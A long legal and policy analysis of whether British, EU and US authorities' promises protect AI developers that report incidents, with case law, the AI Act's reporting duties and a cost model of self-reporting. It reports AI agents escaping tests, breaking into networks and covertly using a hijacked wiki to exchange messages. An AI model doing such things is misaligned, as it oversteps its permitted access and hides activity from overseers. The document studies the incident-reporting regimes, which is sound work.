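If the developer in the example reports its break-in to a British or EU authority, the courts there will be more willing to hold officials to their promises than American courts, which are hostile to estoppel against the government. British and EU courts ask whether the authority created a "legitimate expectation", which it must respect unless it has a good enough reason not to. But they require a clear promise, and the EU's AI Act promises very little to companies that report incidents.

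### What counts as a promise in Britain

The British test comes from a 1990 tax case, *MFK Underwriting*. Agents in the Lloyd's insurance market had asked the Inland Revenue how it would tax certain bonds, and complained when it later taxed them less favourably than they expected. They lost because, Lord Justice Bingham held, they could rely only on a statement that was "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". A taxpayer who wanted such a statement also had to disclose all the relevant facts and make clear that they were asking for a considered ruling. A developer that wants a personal assurance before it reports a break-in might therefore have to describe the break-in first to get an assurance it could rely on.

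Unlike in many American courts, a claimant does not have to prove official misconduct, and it probably does not have to prove that relying on the promise harmed it. In *Finucane* (2019), the UK Supreme Court left the question of harm open, but Lord Kerr wrote that he would have decided it in the claimant's favour. He thought it bad administration to let public bodies abandon undertakings "at whim" just because nobody could show a tangible loss. Reliance still strengthens a claim, since it affects whether breaking the promise would be fair.

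The promise has to come from someone with authority to make it. In *Bloggs 61* (2003), police had told an informer that he would serve his sentence in a special unit for protected witnesses. The Prison Service decided to move him out, and the Court of Appeal held that the police could not bind the Prison Service. A British regulator's assurance to the developer would likewise not normally bind the Crown Prosecution Service, which could bring charges under the Computer Misuse Act.

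### When a British authority may break its promise

Pamela Coughlan, who was severely disabled, agreed in 1993 to move from a hospital to a smaller facility, Mardon House, after the health authority promised that she could live there for life. Five years later the authority decided to close it to save money. The Court of Appeal ruled in *Coughlan* (1999) that the decision was so unfair as to be an abuse of power. The judges weighed the reasons for closure themselves. Courts usually apply a more lenient test to a change of policy, asking only whether a rational authority could have found its reasons sufficient. Coughlan's case was stronger because the authority had made the promise to only a few people and keeping it would mainly cost money.

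In *Paponette* (2010), an appeal from Trinidad and Tobago to the Privy Council in London, minibus owners had moved to a terminal owned by a competing state bus company. The government had promised that the company would not control them, but then gave the company power over the terminal and let it charge them a fee. The judges held that once claimants prove a clear promise, the authority must identify the public interest that justifies breaking it. The government lost because it had offered no evidence of its reasons. This rule is much better for a developer than American estoppel, where the person who relied on the promise carries the burden of proof throughout.

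The government won in *Finucane* although it had clearly broken a promise. Loyalist gunmen murdered the Belfast lawyer Patrick Finucane in 1989, and agents of the state were involved. In 2004 ministers promised a public inquiry. In 2011 a new government decided to have a lawyer review the documents instead, expecting this to be quicker and cheaper. A senior civil servant had asked in an email whether the prime minister really thought it right "to renege" on the promise.

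According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of the ruling, Finucane's widow did have a legitimate expectation of an inquiry, but she had not shown that the government acted in bad faith or without genuine policy grounds. The judges accepted that ministers may depart from a promise more easily when the decision involves broad political questions. (Another government finally ordered the inquiry in 2024.)

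Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court's judgment in Finucane* (2019) criticises the court for asking whether it was "fair" to break the promise without explaining what fairness requires. Earlier judges had asked whether the breach was a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim, a test that courts know how to apply. This uncertainty makes it hard to predict how a court would treat an assurance about AI reports. A regulator that used one developer's own report to penalise it would look rather like the health authority in *Coughlan*. If ministers withdrew the assurance from the whole industry after a serious AI accident, they could cite *Finucane*.

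### A policy that the authority may change

The form in the example, if issued by a British regulator, would not create an expectation that the policy would last, because "may change this policy at any time" is clearly a relevant qualification. But British law can still protect people who have already acted on the policy. In *Bhatt Murphy* (2008), Lord Justice Sedley accepted that nobody can normally expect a policy to stay the same, but said people can expect the authority to apply it fairly to their own cases and not to change it in a way that "unfairly frustrates any reliance" they have legitimately placed on it.

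This distinction matters because the form doesn't specify whether a change applies to reports that the regulator already holds. The developer could accept that the regulator was free to change its policy, but argue that it would be unfair to use a report the developer had submitted in reliance on the old one. The regulator would answer that nobody can legitimately rely on a policy that came with such a warning. The developer has a better chance with this argument than with American estoppel, but the result would depend heavily on what the judge considered fair. A form that expressly allowed the regulator to apply changes to earlier reports would probably defeat the claim.

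If the regulator used the report before withdrawing the policy, the developer could argue more simply that the regulator had to follow its own policy. In *Mandalia* (2015), officials had refused a student's visa application that lacked some bank statements, although their own instructions required them to ask for the statements first. The Supreme Court held that an authority must follow its policy unless it has a good reason not to, even if the applicant did not know that the policy existed. This rule resembles the American one in *Accardi*, but it covers internal guidance that an American court might decline to enforce.

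### The letter that stopped a murder trial

British criminal courts can stop a case as an abuse of process if trying the defendant would be an affront to justice. One recognised example is prosecuting someone after promising not to. The promise usually has to be unequivocal, according to *Abuse of Process*, a guide from the barristers at 33 Bedford Row. In the 2006 case of the preacher Abu Hamza, the Court of Appeal said that the defendant must normally also have acted on the promise to his detriment, and that facts discovered later may justify a prosecution even then.

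In the Central Criminal Court case *The Queen v John Anthony Downey* (2014), a mistaken letter was enough to stop a prosecution. John Downey was charged with murdering four soldiers in the IRA's 1982 bombing in Hyde Park, London.

He was charged after receiving a letter in 2007 under a scheme for people who feared arrest if they returned to the United Kingdom after the Northern Ireland peace agreement. The Irish Times' *Old Bailey trial of Hyde Park bombing suspect collapses* reports that 187 people sought clarification under the scheme.

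The letter told Downey that the police in Northern Ireland did not want him and knew of no other British force that did. But the London police still wanted him over the Hyde Park bombing, an error that the judge called "catastrophic". Downey travelled within the United Kingdom several times before the police arrested him at Gatwick Airport in 2013 (Ekins 2014, *Amnesty and Abuse of Process*). Mr Justice Sweeney stopped the prosecution because of the letter and the authorities' failure to correct it. He recognised a strong public interest in trying people accused of serious crimes, but gave more weight to holding officials to their promises and protecting confidence in the justice system.

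The letter also warned that if other offences came to light, the authorities would deal with them "in the usual way". The prosecution still failed, because the letter had misinformed Downey about an offence for which the police already wanted him. A regulator's warning that it may change its policy is a more serious obstacle for a developer, because it concerns the promise the developer relied on. The developer would do better with a signed letter stating that no British authority intended to act on its particular incident.

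*Downey* is a trial judge's ruling and does not bind other courts. The Attorney General did not appeal, which LCCSA's *An assurance wrongly given and allegations of serious crimes* (2014), a comment circulated by a London solicitors' association, calls very regrettable. Later that year the government told everyone who held such a letter to stop relying on it. That warning could discourage letter holders from travelling, but a company that has already sent in its logs cannot protect itself in a similar way.

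### Promises by EU institutions

For a promise to create a legitimate expectation, EU courts require precise, unconditional and consistent assurances from an authorised and reliable source. The assurances must also comply with the law, so an official cannot create such an expectation by promising something that EU legislation forbids. A business cannot complain about a change that a prudent and alert trader would have foreseen.

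A form that describes a present intention and reserves the right to change it is not unconditional, and it is not precise about how old reports will be treated. A large developer would also struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a change that the form expressly mentioned. The EU test is harder to satisfy than the British one on this point.

The European Commission can still limit its own discretion by publishing guidance. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), the Commission had fined a cartel of district heating pipe makers, calculating the fines under guidelines it published after much of the misconduct had taken place. The EU's Court of Justice held that such guidelines are not law in the full sense, but that the Commission cannot depart from them in an individual case without reasons compatible with equal treatment. The Commission may also breach legitimate expectations if it ignores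 them.

The companies nevertheless lost, because they should have foreseen that the Commission might raise fines. Some had given it evidence under a published leniency notice, expecting it to calculate their fines in the old way. The Court held that the notice entitled them to expect a percentage reduction for cooperating, but not any particular method of calculating the fine before that reduction. A published EU promise about AI reports could therefore bind the Commission, but a court would hold it only to what it had specifically promised. A developer should check whether the promise expressly covers the report, any investigation that starts from it, and later changes of policy.

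### What the AI Act makes companies report

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents without undue delay. They must report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers, and where appropriate to national authorities. Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities.

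Parliament and the member states amended the Act in July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amendments were published on July 24 and entered into force three days later. Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that the main requirements for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

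The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) fills in the details for Article 55. Companies may choose whether to sign it. Its deadlines, set out in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, largely match those in Article 73.

| What happened | First report under the Code | Report under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
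| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

It is unclear whether the Act covers the break-in in the example. Its definition of a serious incident is based on the harms in the table's first, third and fourth rows, and does not mention cyberattacks separately. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, note that the break-in at Hugging Face arguably fell outside that definition, although non-binding Commission guidance includes cybersecurity breaches. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report it, but that similar incidents in future may not have to be reported. OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office.

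The Code requires developers to report much that they would rather keep private. The first report must cover the harm, the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement and the company's response. The company must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must include a root cause analysis, any failures of the company's safeguards and any related pattern of near misses. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

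According to act legal, the Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the AI Office can still read and use the root-cause analysis. Neither Article 55 nor Article 73 prohibits authorities from using a report for enforcement, and Article 73 requires the national authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving one. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice about draft guidance on these reports, lists accountability among the reports' purposes.

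EU law gives companies one protection that the Fifth Amendment does not. In *Orkem* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission, when investigating a cartel, can demand facts and documents but cannot force a company to give answers that would admit an infringement. A developer could argue that a compulsory account of its own failed safeguards comes close to an admission. No court appears to have applied *Orkem* to AI incident reports, and the argument would not protect the developer's logs.

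### Confidentiality under Article 78

Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information that they obtain under the Act. They may request only what is strictly necessary and must delete it when they no longer need it. Article 55 expressly applies these rules to incident reports from general-purpose model providers.

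These rules limit disclosure much more than use. They protect investigations and criminal and administrative proceedings, among other interests, which plainly implies that authorities will use confidential material in such cases. Authorities may also exchange information with each other, and with regulators outside the EU under suitable confidentiality agreements. Officials in Brussels could therefore pass the developer's report to a national regulator without breaching Article 78.

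A rule that limits information to one purpose may still permit derivative use. In 1992 the Court of Justice considered an older competition regulation that restricted how authorities could use information companies gave the Commission. National authorities could not use that information as evidence in their own cases, but the Court did not expect them to suffer "acute amnesia". They could treat it as a reason to open an investigation and then collect their own evidence. If the EU added a similar restriction to the AI Act, it would have to mention leads as well as evidence to protect developers from derivative use.

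### The Commission's lenient year

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, three weeks after the Code appeared. The European Commission said in its *General FAQ* that if signatories did not carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office would "not necessarily" consider that they had broken the Code. It would treat them as acting in good faith and help them comply.

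The Commission gave up little by making this assurance, because it could not yet fine anyone under these rules. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes a one-year grace period before enforcement began, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that until then the AI Office could engage with companies only informally. Companies with models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

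Signing the Code brought a more lasting benefit. The Commission and the member states' AI Board accept it as an adequate way to show compliance, and the Commission tells signatories they will have more legal certainty than companies that use other methods. Under *Dansk Rørindustri*, a signatory could object if the Commission ignored that position in the signatory's case without explanation. But the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the Commission's statements do not restrict the use of incident reports.

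The AI Office's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, as the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. On August 29 the Commission sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests were about model safety and security, and others were about missing summaries of training data, which more than 30 companies had not published. The Commission can fine a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and can follow up by evaluating the model.

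The Commission's response to the summer's break-ins is now a test of how it treats companies that disclose. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the break-ins. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on December 4, reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. Fines could reach 3% of a company's annual sales. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission may treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research.

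The companies disclosed the break-ins in July, during the last days of the lenient year. Both had signed the Code, so they might cite the FAQ's promise to presume good faith. That would probably not help them much, because "not necessarily" is hardly an unconditional promise. The FAQ also covered companies that needed time after signing, not a safeguard that failed a year later, and it concerned commitments under the Code without waiving duties under the Act. The companies have a better argument about timing, since those duties applied in July but the power to fine did not yet apply. The Commission might reply that any failure to assess risk or report properly continued into August.

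A developer that leaves its own failings out of a report to avoid a fine for the incident may risk a fine for the incomplete report. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient. OpenAI filed another report about agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* quotes a Commission spokesperson's warning that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take.

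### Protection from fines in a sandbox

The AI Act gives its firmest protection to companies in regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised testing programs like the one in Texas. Under Article 57, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), authorities may not impose administrative fines for breaches of the Act if the company keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection extends to other laws if the authorities responsible for them helped supervise the system and gave guidance on compliance.

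This safe harbor is in the legislation, so no official can withdraw it by changing a policy. The amendments gave member states another year, until August 2, 2027, to have a sandbox running. They also allow the AI Office to create an EU-level sandbox for certain systems, including those a provider builds on its own general-purpose model.

Suppose the developer had run its cybersecurity test in such a sandbox. If it had followed the plan, the authority could not fine it under the Act for the agent's escape. The company whose network the agent entered could still claim compensation, because Article 57 leaves participants liable for damage to third parties. The authority could suspend the test, and national prosecutors could still bring charges. If the plan had required the developer to cut off internet access, it might lose its protection from fines for leaving a connection open. Article 57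 would not protect a developer that ran the test privately and reported afterwards.

### European laws that protect people who report

EU lawmakers have gone much further in aviation. Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and others to report safety occurrences, normally within 72 hours. It forbids authorities to use the information to attribute blame or liability, or for any purpose other than aviation safety. Member states must not start proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent violations that they learn of only because someone reported them. If they bring administrative or disciplinary proceedings on another basis, they must not use the report against the person who made it or anyone it mentions.

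These protections are binding law, and they apply even to compulsory reports, where people still decide how frank to be.

The regulation does not affect national criminal law, and its protections exclude wilful misconduct. They also exclude a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility, if this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. A similar exception for AI might cover a developer that switched off safeguards and left a connection open. The EU exception is narrower than the one in the American waiver, which excludes anything that was not "inadvertent". The regulation defines a reporter as a natural person, so an AI version would have to protect companies explicitly.

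The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to notify the regulator of most personal data breaches within 72 hours. Under sections 42 and 43 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, authorities may use that notice against the notifier in criminal or administrative fine proceedings only with the notifier's consent. The same rule covers notices to the people whose data the breach exposed.

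German lawyers disagree about how far the rule reaches. Some read the statute's ban on "using" the notice as barring authorities from using it even as a lead. Others doubt that a national law can limit GDPR fines in this way, or that companies need protection from self-incrimination at all. In any case, regulators can act on a complaint from someone else, such as the company the AI agent attacked.

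The rule also covers only the GDPR notice. If the break-in exposed personal data, the developer might have to report the same events to both a German data protection authority and the AI Office. Only the report to the data protection authority would have a use restriction, so a lawyer would want to check both reports before either was sent.

The NIS2 Directive, another EU cybersecurity law, offers weaker protection. It requires operators of essential services to report serious incidents and provides that "the mere act of notification" shall not increase the notifier's liability. Like the Commission's statement about admissions, this protects the decision to report but not the contents of the report.

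### Testing by the UK AI Security Institute

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act's reporting duties, and most of what its government learns about unreleased models comes from voluntary testing. The AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology department, gets early access to leading developers' models. The government's 2023 paper introducing the institute says it is not a regulator and does not determine regulation. According to the institute's published approach to evaluations, it gives developers feedback, leaves release decisions to them, and withholds some technical details from the public because publishing them could be dangerous.

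These statements reassure developers about the institute's own role, but none of them is a promise to keep test data out of an enforcement case. The memorandums of understanding that the government signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 are, by their own terms, voluntary and not legally binding. Without a clear promise about enforcement, a developer has little basis for a legitimate expectation. Any detailed restrictions would have to be in the individual testing agreements, which the government does not routinely publish.

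Even without a promise, the common law places some limits on how public bodies use confidential information. In *Ingenious Media* (2016), the Supreme Court held that the tax authority broke its duty of confidentiality when a senior official spoke off the record to journalists about a businessman's film investment schemes. The court restated the general principle that a public body that receives confidential information for one purpose should not normally use it for another. A developer could invoke this principle if the institute passed its results to a regulator for an unrelated investigation.

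But other public interests can override the principle. In *Woolgar* (2000), police interviewed a nurse after a patient's death and decided not to charge her. The Court of Appeal allowed them to give the interview to her professional regulator, which needed it to protect patients. A court might well allow the institute to share test results after an AI agent had broken into someone's network, particularly if the agent was still a danger to others. A developer that wants firmer protection should ask for a clause in its testing agreement that names the bodies that may receive its data, covers use of the data as an investigative lead, and still applies after the agreement ends.

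## What a revocable promise is worth in practice

A company's lawyers may conclude that no court would enforce an agency's assurance and still advise the company to report, because agencies keep many unenforceable promises and staying silent is also risky. The right advice depends on how likely the agency is to break its promise, and on what happens if the company doesn't report and the agency finds out anyway.

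### The arithmetic of reporting

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) analyzes when people who have caused harm will report themselves. Someone who stays silent pays a penalty only if the authorities investigate, so the average cost of silence is the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. With a one-in-five chance and a $10 million penalty, that is $2 million. Someone who reports pays a smaller, fixed penalty and faces no investigation. People will report if the smaller penalty is no more than the average cost of silence.

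If the authority charges exactly $2 million to people who report, causing the harm costs them as much on average as before, so the scheme makes nobody more careless. The authority saves money because it no longer has to look for people who have come forward. People who dislike risk also gain, because they pay a known amount instead of an uncertain one.

Kaplow and Shavell assume that the authority charges what it said it would. To cover an assurance that the agency can withdraw, the model needs another term. Let p be the chance of detection and F the penalty. Let h be the chance that the assurance fails, meaning that the agency withdraws or ignores it and then imposes the full penalty. Finally, let L be the expected cost of claims that other parties, such as the hacked company, bring because of the report. Silence costs pF and reporting costs hF + L, so reporting is cheaper if

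h < p − L/F

Suppose, for illustration, that in the running example F is $10 million, p is 0.2 and L is $1 million. The expected cost of silence is then $2 million, and the expected cost of reporting is $10 million times h, plus $1 million. Reporting is therefore cheaper only if h is below 0.10. A developer that saw a 15% chance of the assurance failing would expect reporting to cost $2.5 million, which is $500,000 more than keeping quiet.

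A legal duty to report raises the limit on h only slightly. Suppose the developer also faces a $1 million penalty for failing to report, the maximum for a single violation under California's SB 53. It pays that penalty only if someone discovers the incident, so the expected cost of silence rises to 0.2 times $11 million, or $2.2 million, and the limit rises to 0.12.

| Situation | Expected cost of silence | Reporting is cheaper if h is below |
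|---|---|---|
| Starting case (p = 0.2, F = $10 million, L = $1 million) | $2 million | 0.10 |
| Add a $1 million penalty for failing to report | $2.2 million | 0.12 |
| The report exposes the developer to no other claims (L = 0) | $2 million | 0.20 |
| Detection is more likely (p = 0.5) | $5 million | 0.40 |
| Detection is less likely (p = 0.1) | $1 million | Never cheaper |

The last row is the most discouraging for regulators. If the chance of detection is only one in ten, even a promise that could never fail would not make reporting cheaper than staying silent, because the other claims alone cost as much as silence. Such a low chance may be realistic, since the first victims Anthropic contacted had not noticed the intrusions.

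The starting case may overstate the cost of reporting because it assumes that a silent developer never faces the other claims. If the victim would sue anyway once someone exposed the break-in, silence costs $2.2 million and the limit is again 0.12. The model also leaves out other reasons a developer may have to report, such as warning other companies or protecting its reputation.

On the other hand, the assurance has to hold for as long as the agency can bring a case, which is generally five years for a federal civil penalty. If there is a 2% chance each year that the agency will withdraw the promise and penalise the developer, the chance over five years is just under 10%, almost exactly the limit in the starting case. At 3% a year it is about 14%. Kaplow and Shavell counted it as an advantage for cautious companies that they know what they will pay if they report. A revocable assurance removes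 that advantage, because the penalty becomes uncertain whether or not they report.

### Antitrust leniency before and after 1993

The best-known evidence on whether a firmer promise brings in more reports comes from price-fixing. From 1978 the Justice Department's Antitrust Division had a program for companies that confessed to taking part in a cartel. Under it, the first company to confess before an investigation began might escape prosecution "at the discretion of the Division", according to the department's *Antitrust Chief Announces Two Policy Changes* (1993). From August 1993 the division instead promised leniency, meaning no criminal charges, to any such company that met six published conditions.

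Under the old program, about one company a year applied, and none of the applications exposed an international cartel or a large domestic one. *The Evolution of Criminal Antitrust Enforcement Over the Last Two Decades* (Hammond, 2010) reports that the application rate rose nearly twenty-fold after the change. Hammond was the division's deputy head for criminal enforcement and had an interest in the program's success, but the increase is large enough that something must have changed.

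It is harder to say how much of the rise came from making leniency automatic, because the division made two other changes in the same revision. It opened the program to companies already under investigation, and it promised not to charge any executive who came forward with the company and cooperated. An executive facing prison may have cared more about that promise than about the company's own position.

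Penalties were also rising. Congress had raised the maximum corporate fine from $1 million to $10 million in 1990, and other legislation allowed still larger fines based on a cartel's gains or its victims' losses. The average corporate fine in fiscal year 1991 was a little under $320,000. In 1996 Archer Daniels Midland paid $100 million, and in 1999 Hoffmann-La Roche agreed to pay $500 million. For the first time, a foreign executive agreed that year to serve a sentence in an American prison for joining an international cartel. Other governments were setting up leniency programs too, so a company could confess to several of them at once. In the model, higher fines make staying silent more expensive even if the promise is no more reliable than before.

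The new wording did not win companies over immediately either. The Department of Justice later acknowledged that antitrust lawyers were sceptical at first about how its Antitrust Division would apply the policy. The division credited the policy's success partly to its record of applying it consistently and fairly. By 2002, applications were arriving more than once a month (Hammond, 2002, *Status Report*).

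That record is encouraging for anyone who has to rely on a promise in a policy document, because the 1993 promise was also made in a policy document. A successful applicant eventually receives a signed letter that a court can enforce, but it has to admit to a crime first. GAO's *Criminal Cartel Enforcement* (2011), a study by Congress's audit office, mentions only one company whose leniency the division had revoked, Stolt-Nielsen. The study counts 110 successful applications in just 12 of the program's years, which gives a crude estimate of h below 1%.

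An AI developer's own h may be higher. The Antitrust Division both runs the leniency program and makes the charging decisions, whereas an agency that collects AI reports may have no say over the prosecutors. Leniency also works because only the first cartel member to confess qualifies, so each worries that another will confess first. A developer that hides a break-in has no accomplice who might report it, but an employee might. In January 2026 the Justice Department paid its first antitrust whistleblower award, $1 million for information about bid-rigging, according to JD Supra's *Strengthening Investigative Powers Signifies A Continued Appetite For Enforcement*. A similar reward for reporting AI incidents would raise p.

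A 2004 statute provides a rough test of the other terms in the model. Victims of a cartel can normally recover three times their losses, and can collect the whole sum from any one member. The statute lowered L by limiting what leniency applicants owed to the actual damage they had caused, provided they helped the victims. It also raised the maximum corporate fine to $100 million and the maximum prison term from three years to ten. The model predicts more applications after these changes, but the number rose only from 78 in the six years before the statute to 81 in the six years after. Lawyers for the applicants told GAO that the relief from damages had helped slightly, and that prison and fines were the main motives both before and after.

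The statute may still have had some effect. The number of successful applicants who reported cartels unknown to the division nearly doubled, and the division values those reports most. Applications had already reached 25 a year in 2003, so there may have been little room for growth, and GAO could not separate the statute's effect from that of leniency programs abroad. But the result is a reason not to read too much into physicians' survey answers about legal protection and reporting.

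More recent figures fit the model better. Leniency applications fell by 65% worldwide between 2015 and 2021, and Linklaters' *Leniency is back* mentions a common theory that the growth of damages claims was to blame. In the United States, companies may now risk less by staying silent. If they don't expect to be caught, fewer will confess, even if the promise of leniency is perfectly reliable. *2026 Global Cartel Forecast* (Buckland, Fresquez and colleagues, 2026) counts only $6 million in American cartel fines for 2025, nearly $3 billion less than a decade earlier, and more than 4,000 staff left the Justice Department that year.

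More leniency applications do not necessarily mean fewer cartels. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, tested a model against every federal cartel case over 20 years and found patterns consistent with better detection and deterrence. Levenstein and Suslow (2015), in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, studied 524 cartels that the government prosecuted between 1961 and 2013 and found that the stronger leniency policy had no significant effect on how soon cartels broke up, though fewer may have formed. Both studies cover only cartels that prosecutors caught, so neither has direct evidence on those that stayed hidden.

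### The EPA's audit policy

Environmental violations resemble AI incidents more closely than cartels do, because a company can break environmental rules by accident and without accomplices. In December 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency adopted a policy for companies that find, promptly disclose and correct their own violations. The EPA (1995) waives the part of the penalty that reflects the seriousness of a violation if the company found it through a voluntary audit or a sound compliance system, and cuts that part by 75% if the company found it another way. In an April version of the policy, the EPA (1995) had reserved full penalties for criminal conduct, serious actual harm and repeat violations.

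Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, studied which facilities used the policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, which presumably raised their estimate of p. So were facilities with immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed, which some states provided by statute. This is some of the most direct evidence that binding protection brings in reports that a policy alone does not. However, states that chose to pass such laws may differ from other states in other ways that could affect disclosure.

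The reports were not necessarily the ones regulators most needed. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that companies had disclosed with those the EPA had detected itself, and found that the disclosed ones were typically minor. A company has much more to lose by admitting to a toxic spill than to a missing form, particularly if the policy excludes serious harm and the neighbours can sue. An AI scheme with similar terms might collect many reports of near misses and few of break-ins.

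Companies that disclosed did seem to benefit. In a later study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that regulators shifted inspections away from these companies, and that their compliance and environmental performance improved. An AI agency could instead respond to a report by moving the developer to the top of its inspection list. Developers who expect that will see inspections as a drawback of reporting, even if they fully trust the promise about penalties.

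### Why agencies follow policies that do not bind them

For *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, Parrillo interviewed 135 people in government, industry and advocacy groups across eight fields of regulation. He was investigating a frequent complaint from companies that agencies stick too rigidly to guidance that is supposed to be flexible. That complaint might surprise someone who worries about agencies breaking their assurances. Parrillo found that the complaint was sometimes true, and that bad faith was rarely the reason.

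Officials told him that other people wanted them to be consistent. Companies complain if a competitor gets different treatment, and advocacy groups, journalists and Congress ask questions. Officials also fear that one exception will bring many requests for more. Considering a departure from the guidance takes staff time and often a senior official's approval, while following it takes neither. Some officials do not clearly understand the difference between guidance and a rule.

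These habits should protect a developer from an enforcement lawyer who wants to make an exception for one tempting report. The lawyer would have to persuade superiors to depart from a published policy, and other developers would soon hear about it. Because there are only a handful of leading developers, an agency that broke its word to one could quickly lose the trust of the rest.

A developer has much less protection if the head of the agency or the White House changes the policy itself. The staff would probably follow the new policy as faithfully as the old one. Pressure for consistency could also work against the developer. If the agency had just fined a company whose break-in came to light through a victim's complaint, that company might ask why a competitor had not been fined for the same thing.

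The loss of trust also deters an agency from breaking a promise only if that agency suffers the loss. When ICE obtained Medicaid data, it gained addresses, while Medicaid bore the risk that patients would stay away. Similarly, federal prosecutors who used an AI incident report would gain a case, while the agency that collected the report would lose its source of information. A promise is therefore more reliable if the office that makes it can keep the report from everyone who might want to use it.

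### The Cole memorandum

Marijuana sellers learned how quickly a department's leaders can withdraw a policy. In August 2013, after voters in Colorado and Washington had legalised recreational marijuana, Deputy Attorney General James Cole sent federal prosecutors the Justice Department's best-known memo on the drug. He listed eight federal priorities, such as keeping marijuana away from children and the profits away from gangs, and told prosecutors generally to leave other conduct to states that regulated the trade effectively. Businesses took out state licences and filed records with state regulators, which were also evidence of federal crimes.

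On January 4, 2018, Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew the memorandum in a one-page memo that took effect immediately and made no exception for businesses that had opened under the old policy. The courts had already made clear that such businesses could not use the earlier memos as a defence.

Yet no general crackdown on licensed sellers followed. Senator Cory Gardner of Colorado held up Justice Department nominations until President Trump assured him, three months later, that the state's industry was safe. William Barr, who succeeded Sessions, told senators in 2019 that he would not go after companies that had relied on the Cole memorandum.

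h is the probability that the agency will both withdraw its assurance and then penalise an earlier reporter. If there is an even chance of withdrawal, but only a one-in-ten chance that a penalty will follow, h is 0.05, and reporting is still cheaper in the starting case. The marijuana industry, however, had the support of governors, members of Congress and voters in many states. A developer whose agent had broken into a hospital's network could not count on similar support, especially if a public outcry had prompted the policy change.

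Sellers of medical marijuana had a protection that Sessions could not withdraw. Since December 2014, Congress had included a condition, or rider, in the Justice Department's budget that barred the department from spending money to prevent states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), which covered ten cases from California and Washington, the Ninth Circuit held that defendants could have their prosecutions stopped if they had strictly complied with state law, and that they were entitled to a hearing on whether they had. Sessions asked Congress to drop the rider in 2017, but Congress renewed it.

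In *McIntosh*, the court relied on the same constitutional rule about Treasury money that had defeated the pensioner in *Richmond*. This time the rule protected people from prosecution, because Congress itself had withheld the money. The defendants did not have to prove that anyone had misled them or that they had relied on a promise.

The protection could still run out. The Ninth Circuit warned that the rider did not make marijuana legal, and that if Congress restored the funding, the government could prosecute people for what they had done while the rider was in force. A rider that barred an agency from spending money to use AI reports against those who filed them would have the same weakness. It would bind the agency from the day it passed, but Congress would have to keep renewing it for as long as the government could bring a case.

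### The case for keeping promises revocable

The EPA has long discouraged its staff from making assurances. A 1984 policy, summarised in EPA's *Guidance* (1984), ruled out definitive promises, written or oral, not to act on a specific violation, unless they were part of a formal enforcement case. The policy allowed exceptions where a statute provided for such a promise. It also allowed them in extremely unusual cases where the public interest clearly required one and nothing else would work. A senior enforcement official had to agree in advance.

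EPA's *Processing Requests for Use of Enforcement Discretion* (1995) restates the agency's reasons against promising not to enforce. Promises to some companies look unfair to others, and an agency that cannot inspect everyone depends on its credibility to get companies to comply. A promise can also hamper action that later becomes necessary to protect public health. It might even make cases against companies that never received it harder, because they would claim to be in the same position. If the agency wants to change how it applies a rule, it should consider doing so through public rulemaking.

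Each of these reasons has some force for AI reports. An agency publishes its assurance before it knows what the reports will contain. A developer might report a minor intrusion by its agent, and investigators might discover months later that the agent had also copied patients' records from the same network. Another developer might have deliberately sent its agent into a competitor's system and reported the intrusion as an accident. If the agency had irrevocably promised not to use the reports, it would have to build these cases from other evidence, which might not exist.

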